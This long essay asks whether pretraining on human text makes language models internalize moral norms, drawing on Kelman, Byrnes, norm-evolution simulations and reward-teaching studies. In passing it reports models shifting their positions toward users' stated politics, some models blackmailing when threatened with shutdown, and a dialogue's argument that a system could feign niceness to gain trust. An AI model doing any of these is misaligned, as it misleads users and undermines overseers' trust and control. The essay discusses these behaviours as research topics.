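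Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group, and loyalty, authority and purity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these groups, and the closest pair, care and purity, came from different ones. But six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual standard of statistical significance whatever the model had learned.

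Better representations don't necessarily make a model's answers more like people's. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave a moral foundations survey to models from most major developers and found that they relied on different foundations than a nationally representative sample of people did. The differences were larger in more capable models, though post-training could again be the reason.

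### Mimicry and hypocrisy

Two findings suggest that earlier models had learned moral language without holding stable moral views. As Yu and colleagues recount, Simmons reported in 2022 that models adapted their moral justifications to the perceived identity of the person prompting them, which he called "moral mimicry". In 2024, Nunes and colleagues reported "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles models endorsed and their judgements of concrete cases.

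Current models still show something close to moral mimicry. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models' positions on political topics. When a short biography described the user as liberal, every model with enough data moved in a liberal direction, and a conservative biography moved every model the other way. Stated ideology affected their positions much more than hints from the user's race, gender, age or education. Models also followed the slant of politically loaded terms, though changing the term reversed the position of three closed models only 4.2 percent of the time.

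This concerns the position itself, whereas Simmons studied the reasons given for it. Changing one's position to suit a listener is harder to excuse than changing one's reasons, which can be ordinary tact.

Models can also produce different moral outlooks on request. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models told to play conservatives gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while those playing liberals gave more to care and fairness. This is a sign that the models know how the two outlooks differ. The shift toward the user is more worrying because nobody asked for it.

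Pretraining is one plausible explanation. People often talk with others who share their politics, so a model that predicts conversations well should predict a liberal reply to a liberal. Post-training could also be responsible, if people give higher ratings to answers they agree with. Running the same test on base models would help separate the two explanations.

Gaps between principle and practice persist, and researchers have begun to measure them more strictly. Nunes and colleagues compared two kinds of statement, while *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a statement with an action. It first asks a model what somebody else ought to do in a situation, then puts the model in that situation and records what it does. Each scenario has a matching version without the pressure to misbehave, and further checks estimate how much of the gap comes from random variation or the change in wording.

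The paper concludes that post-training determines whether models act on their own moral judgement. If that is right, a base model's knowledge of norms largely doesn't determine how it behaves. People also know norms that they don't always follow, and psychologists have studied this gap for decades.

Part of the difficulty may be that text describes both what people should do and what they do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates these by asking models what would be right, what a person would probably do, and what the model itself would decide. The dilemmas are about whether to report a crime, and they vary in how severe the crime is and how close the witness is to the offender. The models' decisions agreed strongly with people's, but their agreement on the moral values involved was uneven. Among post-trained versions of OLMo, the type of post-training and the model's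 size could both affect how it balanced what is right against what people would do.

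## Predicting a norm and being moved by it

Pretraining teaches a model a good deal about what people approve of. It is much less clear whether a system that has only learned to predict norms could ever follow one for its own sake. Psychologists and anthropologists have long asked the same question about people, who also know many norms they don't care about.

### Degrees of internalization

*The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, an article on the evolution of human groups, describes internalized norms as goals in themselves. People know these norms and are also motivated to follow them, whatever the other payoffs and penalties. Internalization saves people from working out each time whether a norm is worth following, but it also makes them less flexible.

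The social psychologist Herbert Kelman developed a finer scheme in the 1950s. Kelman (2006) explains in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that people accept influence from others through three processes, and that each leads to behaviour that appears under different conditions.

| Process | Why the person goes along | When the behaviour appears | A host who feeds guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | When the people with influence can observe it | Does so if the neighbours will hear about it |
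| Identification | To maintain a relationship that is part of the person's identity | When that relationship is on the person's mind | Does so when thinking of what the family stands for |
| Internalization | Because the behaviour fits the person's own values | Whenever those values are relevant | Does so for a stranger who will never tell anyone |

"Compliance" is narrower here than in Heyes's definition, which covers any behaviour that the group approves of.

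Kelman tested the scheme in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as someone with power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three opinion questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, another with only a reminder of the speaker, and the last with neither.

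Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a changed opinion only under surveillance. Those who had heard the attractive speaker needed the reminder, and those who had heard the credible speaker needed neither. Researchers could apply the same method to a language model, inferring the kind of influence from the conditions under which its effects appear. One lapse would not prove much, however, because another value or the pressure of the situation sometimes overrides even an internalized value.

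An earlier study by Kelman showed that reward can work against internalization. Seventh graders received a message about comic books that contradicted their own views, and then wrote essays on the subject. Strong encouragement and a guaranteed reward produced the most essays supporting the message. But students who were freer to write what they liked changed their opinions more.

*The Domestication of Machismo in Brazil*, a study of religion and men's gender roles, summarizes the anthropologist Melford Spiro's account of internalization as a sequence of stages. A person first encounters a norm, then learns it without acting on it, and then absorbs it into their thinking and behaviour. Finally, the norm becomes part of their self-image and organizes and motivates what they do. Critics have objected to Spiro's metaphor of "depth", and some knowledge, such as bodily habits, may skip the early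 stages.

Most everyday conformity doesn't require the last stage. Lizardo's *The shallowness of deep culture or the deepness of shallow culture?* discusses the sociologist Ann Swidler's view that people "know much more culture than they use" and hold most of it lightly. Many people who live far from their mothers phone them on Mother's Day whether they feel like it or not, because a missed call would signal ingratitude. Lizardo compares this kind of culture to a traffic light rather than an engine. He also complains that Swidler never explains what makes a belief "deeply" held rather than superficial.

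People don't hold every human norm deeply, so it would be unfair to expect a model to. But drivers stop at a traffic light only if they want to avoid a crash or a fine. Similarly, the reluctant caller calls because they mind what other people would think, and someone who didn't mind could ignore the holiday.

### Knowing every norm and caring about none

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, asks readers to see the world as a person with no innate social drives, or a callous sociopath, would see it. This observer sees Ahmed wait a few minutes in a queue that bothers nobody and then get an ice cream. The observer has learned what Ahmed wants and how to get an ice cream, but nothing about what anyone *ought* to do. The observer has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream.

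Understanding other people's minds doesn't make someone care about them or their norms. Hunters and soldiers work out what an animal or an enemy is thinking in order to kill it. A record of good behaviour doesn't show that someone is moved by norms either, since they may follow them in the 95 percent of situations where doing so benefits them and break them in the other 5 percent. Byrnes claims that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others have accidentally taught them to fake empathy better.

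Most people react to Ahmed differently. They may feel sorry for him because he looks sad, or decide that the ice-cream window is for losers. Byrnes attributes these reactions to an innate motivation to fit in and follow norms. Because nearly everyone has it, people assume that learning about a norm naturally brings some desire to follow it. He thinks we should expect indifference from any learner without social drives.

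In Kelman's scheme, the indifferent observer can comply with other people's norms but has no basis for anything beyond compliance, having neither a wish to belong nor concern for others. The case shows that someone can know norms without being motivated to follow them, even if no actual person is quite so extreme. It doesn't show that only inborn drives could connect that knowledge to motivation.

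### How an observation becomes an action

Spiro's sequence assumes that learning a norm and adding it to one's own behaviour are separate steps. In pretraining they are the same step, and this is where Byrnes begins his main argument:

1. When a model in pretraining observes that the next letter is "a", training turns this observation into the behaviour of writing "a" in that context.
2. People have no such route. Someone watching another person predicts sights and sounds, but acting means sending commands to one's own arms and mouth, and there is no simple way to translate between the two.
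3. People therefore imitate others because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it.
4. What they want depends ultimately on reward signals, which come from innate drives.
5. A pretrained model imitates people without wanting to, so it does not learn from them as a child does.

In the earlier example of the hungry guest, one update raised the probability of "hungry" from 0.25 to 0.27. The 0.27 is the model's estimate of the chance that the author's next word is "hungry". If the program picks words at random according to their probabilities, it is also the chance that the model will write "hungry" itself. The prediction leads directly to the model's own output, without any step that assesses whether the author is worth copying.

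Byrnes points out that you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does, even though you could learn the same facts about skateboarding from either person.

In an online exchange about raising an AI like a child, Byrnes described a system that watches a family through a camera and learns only to predict the next frame of video and sound. When the mother says "How are", the system predicts the rest of her sentence. It will predict "I'm hungry" when someone in the family is likely to be hungry, but it will never use the words as a child does, to get food when it is hungry itself. If engineers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal wouldn't help to predict the video.

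Byrnes estimates that imitation of humans accounts for 99 percent of the explanation when a current model does something competent. He illustrates this with admittedly invented probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Doublings gained at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
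| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

The last column counts how many times the probability doubles, and by that count pretraining accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement. The count supports his general point about competence, but it is a poor measure of where a model's values come from, because most of the doublings go into writing coherent mathematics at all. A fluent model needs less than one doubling to go from treating a guest well half the time to doing so 99 percent of the time. A small amount of post-training could therefore determine how the model treats people, even if pretraining supplied nearly all its abilities.

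### More direct than childhood

Byrnes's argument weakens the comparison with children but strengthens the conclusion people want to draw from it. A child chooses whom to copy, may forget what they saw, and may want something else more. Pretraining puts human conduct into the model's output without any of these obstacles.

Byrnes thinks this is why current models mostly seem nice. People who behave kindly in internet text seldom go on to betray anyone, so a model that copies their behaviour usually stays kind too. It also picks up human-like desires, habits and beliefs, since these underlie the behaviour. He does not expect the niceness to last if developers rely more and more on reinforcement learning.

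We normally trust kindness in other people because we know nearly everyone has social drives. Byrnes thinks people can also trust a current model's kindness, because the model copies people who have those drives. He adds that models sometimes generalize in ways that people would not, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. Models' training text also differs from human behaviour, because it includes a lot of fiction and raw data.

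The claim that human-like desires come along with the behaviour needs more support than the rest. Representing what a character wants would help a model predict many of that character's actions, and this representation could then guide what the model writes, much as a desire would. But the next document may be about someone who wants the opposite. Pretraining therefore encourages the model to represent each person's desires in turn, but it is not obvious why the model would keep any of them after the document ends.

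### Absorbing a value without reward

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that human wanting always comes from innate drives. If Millidge is right that values are learned concepts only loosely tied to drives, people can care about something largely because of what they have learned. In a discussion with Byrnes, one commenter similarly argued that much of morality comes from culture, which people learn by prediction, and noted that for most of history people showed no compassion for suffering right in front of them.

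Byrnes agreed that models absorb culture by prediction, but he thought people absorb it instead because their drives make them want to, and that they copy high-status people in particular. In his view, compassion is innate, but so are spite and the desire for power, and different moral movements draw on different drives. He pointed out that no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because nothing in human nature makes anyone care about that.

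The example is less decisive than it looks, because cultures do get people to care intensely about things with little natural appeal, such as the colour of a football shirt or the correct way to fold a flag. Byrnes could reply that the motivation comes from a desire to belong. But that desire can make people care about almost anything, so culture would still determine most of what they value.

Another commenter drew on Heyes to suggest that people absorb some culture without any reward. At around 8 to 12 months, infants come to understand that objects still exist when out of sight. The commenter thought they might learn this from living among adults who take it for granted, rather than because it is useful to them. Children also pick up assumptions about agency and social relations from the grammar of their language. If they absorb kindness in the same way, it might be more robust than Byrnes's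 account implies.

Byrnes doubted that children learn from their culture that objects persist. Nobody has raised children among adults who think objects vanish, so it is hard to see what evidence could show that culture is the source. He also cited a study in which chicks behaved as if they understood that objects persist, although they had met no other animal and had never been in a situation where the idea would have helped them predict anything.

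He then distinguished two reasons for imitation. If you want an apple and see someone take one from a cabinet, you may go to the same cabinet because they have shown you how to satisfy a desire you already had. But if all the cool children at school start skateboarding, your social instincts may produce a new desire by making skateboarding itself seem attractive.

Byrnes's most important reply was that kindness can't be a default assumption, because people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest. They choose how to act each time they deal with someone, and the choice depends on everything they want. The commenter accepted that human motivation mostly comes from innate systems, but still wondered whether early imitation might shape those systems and so produce social drives that are partly learned.

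Byrnes is right that kindness differs from a belief about objects. A failed prediction can correct a false belief, as when a child who thought a hidden toy was gone finds it where she left it, but no prediction fails when she decides to keep the toy. However, Byrnes goes too far in treating every kind act as a choice. People know they could push to the front of a queue, but on most days they don't think of it. Lizardo describes a slow kind of learning in which long exposure to consistent patterns leaves people with habits and emotional associations but few memories of particular occasions. This sounds rather like pretraining, apart from the emotions.

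Heyes's theory also supports the commenter less than it seems to, because she thinks toddlers learn to comply mainly through social rewards. She and Byrnes disagree about how specialized children's inborn mechanisms are, but both attribute much of this early learning to reward.

### The lever and the machinery

In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to the idea of making an AI kind by giving it kind parents. He compared it to a story he had heard from a science-fiction programme. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pull off the lever that controls this power and install it in their own ship. In the story this works. Yudkowsky called the mistake the detached lever fallacy.

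Loving parents affect a child because evolution has built a human brain that responds to them. People notice upbringing because it varies from family to family, but they overlook the brain's role since every child has one. A lizard sent to college would not learn what a human student learns, because it lacks that brain.

Yudkowsky supported this with a point from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more complicated genes than one that always has a thick coat, because its body must also detect cold and trigger the coat's growth in response. Likewise, a creature that becomes kind when others treat it kindly needs more machinery than one that is kind regardless. Children also do more than copy their culture. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of fragments from several languages turn it into a new language with a full grammar.

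When a reader asked whether a grown AI would not still depend on its environment, Yudkowsky replied that this would depend on how its programmers had built that dependence in. Byrnes has since given the example of a program built to learn chess and placed in a loving home. It might wander around until it found a chessboard and then play against itself for ten years, so it would not get the upbringing a child would get there.

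The objection is sound when people compare post-training to parental love, or expect praise to affect a machine as it affects a child. It has less force against the claim that pretraining text shapes conduct, because gradient descent on the prediction loss does respond to human writing, by making the model copy it. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI with unspecified internal workings, whereas experiments by Tice and colleagues show that a model's behaviour varies with the text it was trained on. A later commenter warned of the opposite error, refusing to recognise human qualities in an imitation that has acquired them.

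### Playing a drunk

A model could also copy human conduct while being quite different underneath. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue in play form, compares such a model to an actress. Doomimir, a pessimist about AI, says that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. You need to know what the drinkers know as well as what you know yourself, and being drunk would only get in the way. For the same reason, he argues, a system can predict nice people without being nice.

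Simplicia, the optimist, replies that the same argument would wrongly imply that networks can't do arithmetic. Researchers have trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks learned to arrange the numbers in a circle, and their method also gave correct answers to sums they had not seen. A network that predicts the answers this way is doing arithmetic. Doomimir answers that arithmetic is only knowledge, whereas drunkenness and kindness involve something more.

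Simplicia then says that safety requires only nice behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the actress is "really drunk" as long as she stays in character. Doomimir doubts that she will, because a capable system will search for new ways to reach its goals, and good performances during training don't reveal what those goals are. The system may have an accurate model of a nice person and use it to win approval, as an employee can know what the boss wants without wanting it too.

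This assumes that the system already contains an agent with goals, which consults the model of a nice person. Simplicia denies this, saying "The model is the model." Doomimir replies, "For now", because he expects more powerful systems to have something like a component that holds goals.

Simplicia has the stronger argument about base models. Pretraining doesn't reward pursuing a goal in secret, so it is hard to see where an actress with her own goals would come from. But even without an actress, the characters a model produces can still be insincere or villainous.

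Doomimir is also right that being nice would interfere with prediction. Suppose that in 60 of every 100 similar stories, the person who finds a wallet returns it. A model that gives this outcome a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67 nats, while a model that leans toward honesty and gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98. Training reduces loss, so it would remove that leaning, as it would a leaning toward theft. Pretraining therefore penalizes a model for being more honest than the people in its training text, at least in the kinds of story that text contains.

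### Observations that would separate the views

This makes a simple version of Kelman's experiment hard to interpret. Researchers could have a base model finish stories about lost wallets, some with a witness and some without, and see whether the finder is less honest when alone. But if people in the corpus are less honest when alone, a perfect predictor will write them that way. The result would show how well the model had learned about people's compliance rather than what its own motives are.

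The skateboarder example suggests a better experiment. Researchers could train copies of a base model on stories in which admired people follow one invented custom and despised people follow another, with equal numbers of each. They would then test which custom each model assigns to characters it knows nothing about. Both customs should appear about equally often if pretraining simply turns observations into behaviour, but the admired people's custom should appear more often if the model learns somewhat as children do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model can learn more from a reliable source than from an unreliable one, but being reliable is different from being admired. The stories also couldn't show anyone imitating the admired people, because the model could then learn the preference as one more fact about human behaviour.

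Another experiment would test how hard it is to train a norm out of a model. Researchers could slightly reward one copy of a base model for writing characters who cheat their guests, and another for dropping an equally common habit with no moral importance, such as beginning letters with "Dear". If the norm is only a frequent pattern, both should fade at about the same rate. If the norm faded more slowly, that would suggest it plays a larger part in the model's behaviour, though the cause could also be that morality is connected to more topics than the opening of a letter.

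Evidence about people would help decide between Byrnes and Millidge. Byrnes's view implies that someone with very weak social drives but normal exposure to language and culture will know the norms and not care about them. If such people often came to care about others through reading, reflection or conversation, that would suggest learned concepts can motivate people more than he thinks. Researchers would need to measure caring by what people give up for others, because someone who doesn't care could still answer questions as if they did.

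The two characters in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* disagree about how much anyone can learn from testing a machine. Simplicia mentions a game-playing program that was trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went right, because its training had never distinguished getting the coin from going right. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few percent of the training games fixed this. Simplicia expects that other differences between what developers wanted and what a system learned will also show up in its behaviour under some conditions.

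Doomimir replies that a con man may repay a $5 loan so that you will lend him more. Good behaviour when little is at stake would then be part of the deception. This is a serious problem for testing any system that plans ahead and takes into account that people are deciding whether to trust it. It is less of a problem for a base model, because training didn't reward it for winning anyone's trust.

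## Learning without anything to lose

One natural objection to comparing a language model with a child is that it is hard to say what the model has at stake during pretraining. Children learn norms while they are hungry, tired and eager for company, whereas a model is trained on descriptions of people in those states.

The objection that a model has no "lived stakes" combines three differences between children and models. A child has a vulnerable body, gains or loses by following norms, and learns from people who visibly make sacrifices for what they teach. A learner could have any one of these without the others.

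### A vulnerable body

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose machines that regulate their own condition much as living things do, and think that such machines might acquire a source of motivation akin to feeling. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals they are. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, to stay alive, and for that it has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within limits. This process is called homeostasis, and in creatures with minds, feelings express how well it is going.

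In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a simple version in software. Their network classifies images such as handwritten digits, and the digits can excite or inhibit the network, which changes its learning rate, the size of the steps it takes in training. The images it classifies therefore affect how well it can keep learning. When the researchers changed which labels went with which images, this network adapted better than networks without the feature, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were most frequent.

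The experiment shows that engineers can make a network depend on the things it classifies. But the network depended on them only for its ability to adapt, and it is doubtful that a lower learning rate harms a network in any sense that matters to it.

The argument also doesn't explain how a learner gets from caring about itself to caring about anyone else. At most, a vulnerable body explains how it comes to care about something. Byrnes's callous observer has a body and wants ice cream, but is indifferent to the people in the queue. A body can even give someone reasons to break norms, since a starving host has more reason to hide the food. In tests, some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown, so giving a machine a real drive to preserve itself could make it behave worse.

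### What conforming costs

Following a norm often means giving something up, so it is puzzling that natural selection produced people who do it willingly. Gavrilets and Richerson studied this puzzle with computer simulations in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017). Kido and Takezawa rebuilt and extended those simulations in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (2024).

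In the rebuilt version, people live in groups of 16 and face 40 rounds of a shared task. Each person decides whether to cooperate (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and whether to punish (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Everyone shares the benefits of the task, but only cooperators pay for them. Punishers pay a cost to harm every defector in the group. From time to time, each person switches to whatever combination would give the highest utility, judging by what the others did in the previous round. Leaving out conformity, which Kido and Takezawa added, the utility is:

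u = (1 − α)π + α(vx + wy)

Here π is the person's material payoff, v is the value that the group's norm places on cooperation, and w is the value it places on punishment. The important variable is α, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the person has internalized the norm. At 0 the person considers only the payoff, and at 1 only the norm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that cooperating brings a person a net loss of 0.3, and that v and w are both 0.5. The person cooperates if 0.5α is greater than 0.3(1 − α), that is, if α is above 0.375. If punishing brings a loss of only 0.1, a person will punish with an α above about 0.17. Now suppose the punishers in the group take a total of 0.4 from each defector. Even someone with an α of 0 will then cooperate, because they would lose more by defecting.

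In the simulation, people inherit α genetically, and their reproduction depends on their material payoffs, not their utility. Selection within a group therefore always works against internalization, but more cooperative groups are more likely to survive and replicate. Kido and Takezawa started with values of α between 0 and 0.05 and ran the simulation for 30,000 generations, with half of every group moving to other groups each generation.

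Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalization evolves under a wide range of conditions, usually to an intermediate level. It evolves much more easily if groups promote punishing free riders, and promoting cooperation alone is not effective. Kido and Takezawa tested 121 combinations of v and w and got broadly the same result. When the norm valued punishment highly enough compared with cooperation, α settled between 0.2 and 0.4, more than 80 percent of people cooperated, and 30 to 50 percent punished. But with v at 1 and w at 0.5, only about 3 percent cooperated, probably because free riders exploit people who have internalized a norm of cooperating.

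The successful societies contained both vigilantes, who had strongly internalized the norm, and selfish people, who cooperated to avoid punishment. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021), which models internalization as conforming to the group's majority, also found that a minority of internalizers can raise cooperation among everyone else. So a society can behave well even when many of its members cooperate only out of self-interest.

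The model depends on several assumptions. The norm comes from outside, never changes, and never favours anything antisocial. In groups that have punishers, every defector is punished, which doesn't happen in most real communities. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* adds that Gavrilets and Richerson assume people can already learn norms by reinforcement. Selection between groups also has to be strong enough to outweigh selection within them. The simulations therefore show how an inborn readiness to internalize norms *could* have evolved, but not that internalizing a norm always requires one.

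### Whether training loss is a stake

In ordinary pretraining, a bad prediction doesn't deprive the model of food or company. The model doesn't even receive the loss as an input, though the loss is the obvious candidate for what it has at stake.

The loss also doesn't work like π in Gavrilets and Richerson's model, where agents can gain something by defecting. A language model gains nothing by giving "early" a higher probability than "hungry", so it has no temptation to resist. On the usual view, the loss changes the learner as water changes a river bed, without anything in the learner gaining or suffering by it.

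There are two serious reasons to doubt this. Some neuroscientists think the brain works largely by reducing prediction errors, and that feelings such as hunger are part of that process. If they are right, a model's loss and a person's discomfort may have more in common than they seem to. The second reason is that evolution produced animals that suffer by selecting among genes, which don't. So we can't infer that a trained model cares about nothing just because nothing was at stake for it during training.

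The point about evolution is correct, but it only leaves the possibility open. Evolution produced hunger because animals that felt it looked for food and survived. Pretraining would produce something similar only if that helped the model predict text. Representing a character's hunger helps, but giving the model its own hunger would not, as Byrnes argued about the system watching a family. The comparison with prediction errors in the brain has a related problem, because hunger concerns the condition of the body doing the predicting, while the loss concerns a document somebody else wrote.

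Developers could try to give models something to lose. In the online exchange about raising an AI like a child, Byrnes's opponent imagined several language models that send each other messages while they learn to predict text. Each would have information that could help the others predict better. If a model lied, the others would stop sharing information with it, so it would have a reason to be honest. Byrnes doubted that communication leads to kindness, because he had known high-functioning sociopaths who communicated at least as much as anyone else. Even if the proposal worked, the models might learn only that honesty is useful, which would be compliance in Kelman's sense.

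### Teachers who pay for what they teach

Speakers can easily spread beliefs they don't hold. Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that learners guard against this by watching what their teachers do, especially when they do things that wouldn't be worth doing unless they believed what they taught. A grandmother who tells a child to feed guests may only be repeating a proverb. If she gives a guest her own dinner and goes to bed hungry, the child has much better evidence that she means it.

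Seeing someone give up their dinner for a guest is stronger evidence that they are committed to hospitality than hearing them praise it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of committed people praise hospitality, but so do 60 percent of everyone else. A child who first thought a person equally likely to be committed or not should be 60 percent confident that they are after hearing the praise. Suppose also that half of committed people would give up their dinner, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. If the child saw the person do that instead, they should be 91 percent confident.

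*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* similarly argues that when a group depends on sharing food, it makes sense to prefer partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. But motives are hard to see, so a sign of them is reliable only if giving it requires some sacrifice, even when people can talk about their motives.

Text mostly records what people say, and some of it is insincere in ways that are hard to detect. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) describes a simulation by Centola and colleagues in which people publicly enforce a norm they privately oppose. People who give in to social pressure may then punish others for behaviour they secretly approve of. Under some conditions, a small group can start a cascade that ends with almost everyone following and enforcing the norm. A corpus from such a society would contain a lot of praise for the norm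 and very little sign that most people opposed it.

Text also records what people gave up for their commitments, but this only partly answers the objection. Diaries, court records and obituaries describe people who went to prison or lost their jobs over a principle. A model that has read many accounts of strikes could learn that someone who has gone six weeks without wages is unlikely to accept a small offer. But a novelist can invent a martyr, so a written account of a sacrifice is easier to fake than the grandmother's going hungry for a night.

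Henrich's learner, the child who sees the grandmother go without, becomes more willing to adopt her belief. Pretraining on a record of her sacrifice, even an accurate one, makes a model better at predicting what people like her say and do. To test whether it does more, researchers could change the proposed experiment on admired and despised people so that followers of one invented custom make sacrifices for it while followers of the other only recommend it. If the model then preferred the custom people had sacrificed for when choosing for new characters, that would suggest that accounts of sacrifice affect more than the model's knowledge of the people who made them.

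### Norms learned second-hand

Everyone learns some norms without suffering the consequences of breaking them. Most people who think perjury is wrong have never lied in court or met anyone who went to prison for it. They learned the norm from stories, the news, or hearing how adults talked about liars. If people can learn norms this way, a model's lack of first-hand experience seems less important.

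But people who learn a norm second-hand already have things they want and can lose. Heyes's toddler, who learns from seeing another child hugged for sharing, likes hugs too. Readers of a novel about betrayal have usually been let down by a friend. People can learn a norm without first-hand experience of it, but that doesn't show that someone who had never wanted or lost anything would learn to care from stories.

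In the online exchange about raising an AI, Byrnes objected that language models have no bodies and take no actions, so they could not have anything like a human childhood. His opponent replied that bodies seem irrelevant. Byrnes then considered a harder case, a child with paralysed arms and legs, and readily agreed that such a child can grow into a lovely adult.

The example of a paralysed child is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning values requires walking around and handling things. But a paralysed child, though much less able to act, still has nearly all the stakes that other children have. The child still gets hungry and lonely, enjoys company, and depends on other people even more than most children do. Most paralysed children can also affect those around them by speaking, smiling or crying. To show that stakes don't matter, we would need a child who had never minded anything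 that happened, and it is hard to see how such a child could survive.

### Knowing, acting and holding on

A learner needs hardly anything at stake to learn a community's norms. Having something to lose can get in the way, because people distort their beliefs about right and wrong to excuse what they want to do. In one of the models that Gavrilets and colleagues review, making people more averse to immorality can lead to more immoral behaviour, because they persuade themselves that what they are doing is fine. A language model in pretraining has no such motive, although its training text includes other people's excuses. Displays of commitment that require sacrifice are the one kind of stake that clearly helps with knowledge, because they help a learner separate the norms people live by from those they only profess.

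Acting on a norm may not require stakes either. *How we learn social norms* suggests that people might store an internalized norm in several ways: as one of their values, as a fact about what the majority does, or as a default for uncertain situations. A default requires no body or payoff, and a base model's most likely output could work like one. But people who have internalized a norm also react emotionally when someone else breaks it, and it is unclear why a default alone would cause that.

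Defaults based on what is common can also be fragile. In one version of Kido and Takezawa's simulation, people began with a fairly strong tendency to copy those around them. About 60 percent ended up cooperating even when the norm placed no value on cooperation or punishment. When cooperative groups like these played another 40 rounds, their cooperation was stable only as long as enough people kept cooperating.

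The costs of conforming matter most when a norm comes under pressure. If we remove the material payoff from the utility equation, only α(vx + wy) remains, so an agent with an α of 0.01 and an agent with an α of 0.9 behave identically, cooperating and punishing every time. Both look like the people Gavrilets and Richerson call "oversocialized", who make extreme sacrifices for their group whatever the material cost, but neither agent is sacrificing anything. If we restore the costs from the earlier example and there are no punishers, the agent with an α of 0.01 stops cooperating at once, while the agent with an α of 0.9 continues.

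A base model's good conduct also doesn't show whether it is committed to a norm, because pretraining gives it nothing to gain by behaving badly. Later training that rewards a model for completing tasks creates a conflict. The reward may mean no more to the model than the loss did, but it can push the model's behaviour away from the norm. Researchers could therefore train copies of a model to run a hotel, give each copy a larger reward than the last for turning away guests who have nowhere else to go, and record how large the reward has to be before a copy turns them away. It would be unreasonable to expect a model to resist every reward, because, as Gavrilets and colleagues note, people also disregard their personal norms when following them requires too great a sacrifice.

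## Learning without being corrected

A child who takes the last biscuit from a guest's plate will probably be told off. A model in pretraining never gets this sort of correction, because it takes no actions that anyone could object to.

### What correction adds to watching

A child who only watches other people has to guess which parts of their behavior matter. Suppose a girl sees her father serve a guest before anyone else. He also smiles, gets out the good plates and asks about the journey, and any of these might be what good hosts have to do. If she later helps herself first and he says "Guests first", she learns that the order of serving matters. He is also correcting a mistake she was inclined to make herself. She would learn about that mistake from watching only if someone else made it in front of her.

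Parents often add a reason for the rule, such as "She's been travelling all day." The reason helps the girl work out what to do for a guest who is tired but not hungry. Giving reasons may help explain the link Heyes cites between moral discussion and moral development.

The correction's force also depends on the girl wanting the approval of the person who corrects her. In the online exchange about raising an AI, Byrnes made a similar point about playmates. Children mostly play together because they want to, and a child who didn't want to play would lose nothing if the others shut her out for cheating. A machine without such wants could still use the information in a correction, including the reason for it, but anger and approval would have no effect on it.

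### Praise and blame as messages

Psychologists have often assumed that praise and blame work through the same learning mechanisms as any other reward and punishment, as Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special*. On this view, a hug for using the toilet makes a toddler use it more, just as food makes a rat press a lever more. The toddler could also take the hug as a message and reason that using the toilet must be right, since it pleased his parents.

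Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found a way to tell which of these ideas teachers have in mind. Both ideas lead to the same feedback for a single act, but they can lead to different feedback when a task has several steps. Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk four steps along a garden path into the house, and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that treats biscuits as messages walks straight in and gets four, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible can get more by stepping forward and back. If the owner allows ten steps, it can do this three times and then walk in with seven biscuits, and if there is no limit on steps, it has no reason to go in.

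The researchers call this a positive reward cycle. Teachers only need to avoid creating one, for example by saving the biscuits for the house, if they think of biscuits as incentives rather than messages.

In the first experiment, 39 adults gave virtual dogs feedback on every possible move on a grid of nine squares, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop that gave the dog a net reward each time it returned to where it began. A six-step loop through the flowerbeds and back to the start earned an average total of 1.20, on a scale where the largest single reward was 1. Only 15 participants clearly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking the wrong way, which neither idea had predicted.

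In later experiments, the learner changed in response to the feedback. It was a program that either maximized reward or treated each reward as evidence of what the teacher wanted. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the second kind to the house. When a learner exploited the rewards along the way, participants didn't reduce those rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a simulated four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto a white carpet, and the feedback ranged from harsh scolding to high praise.

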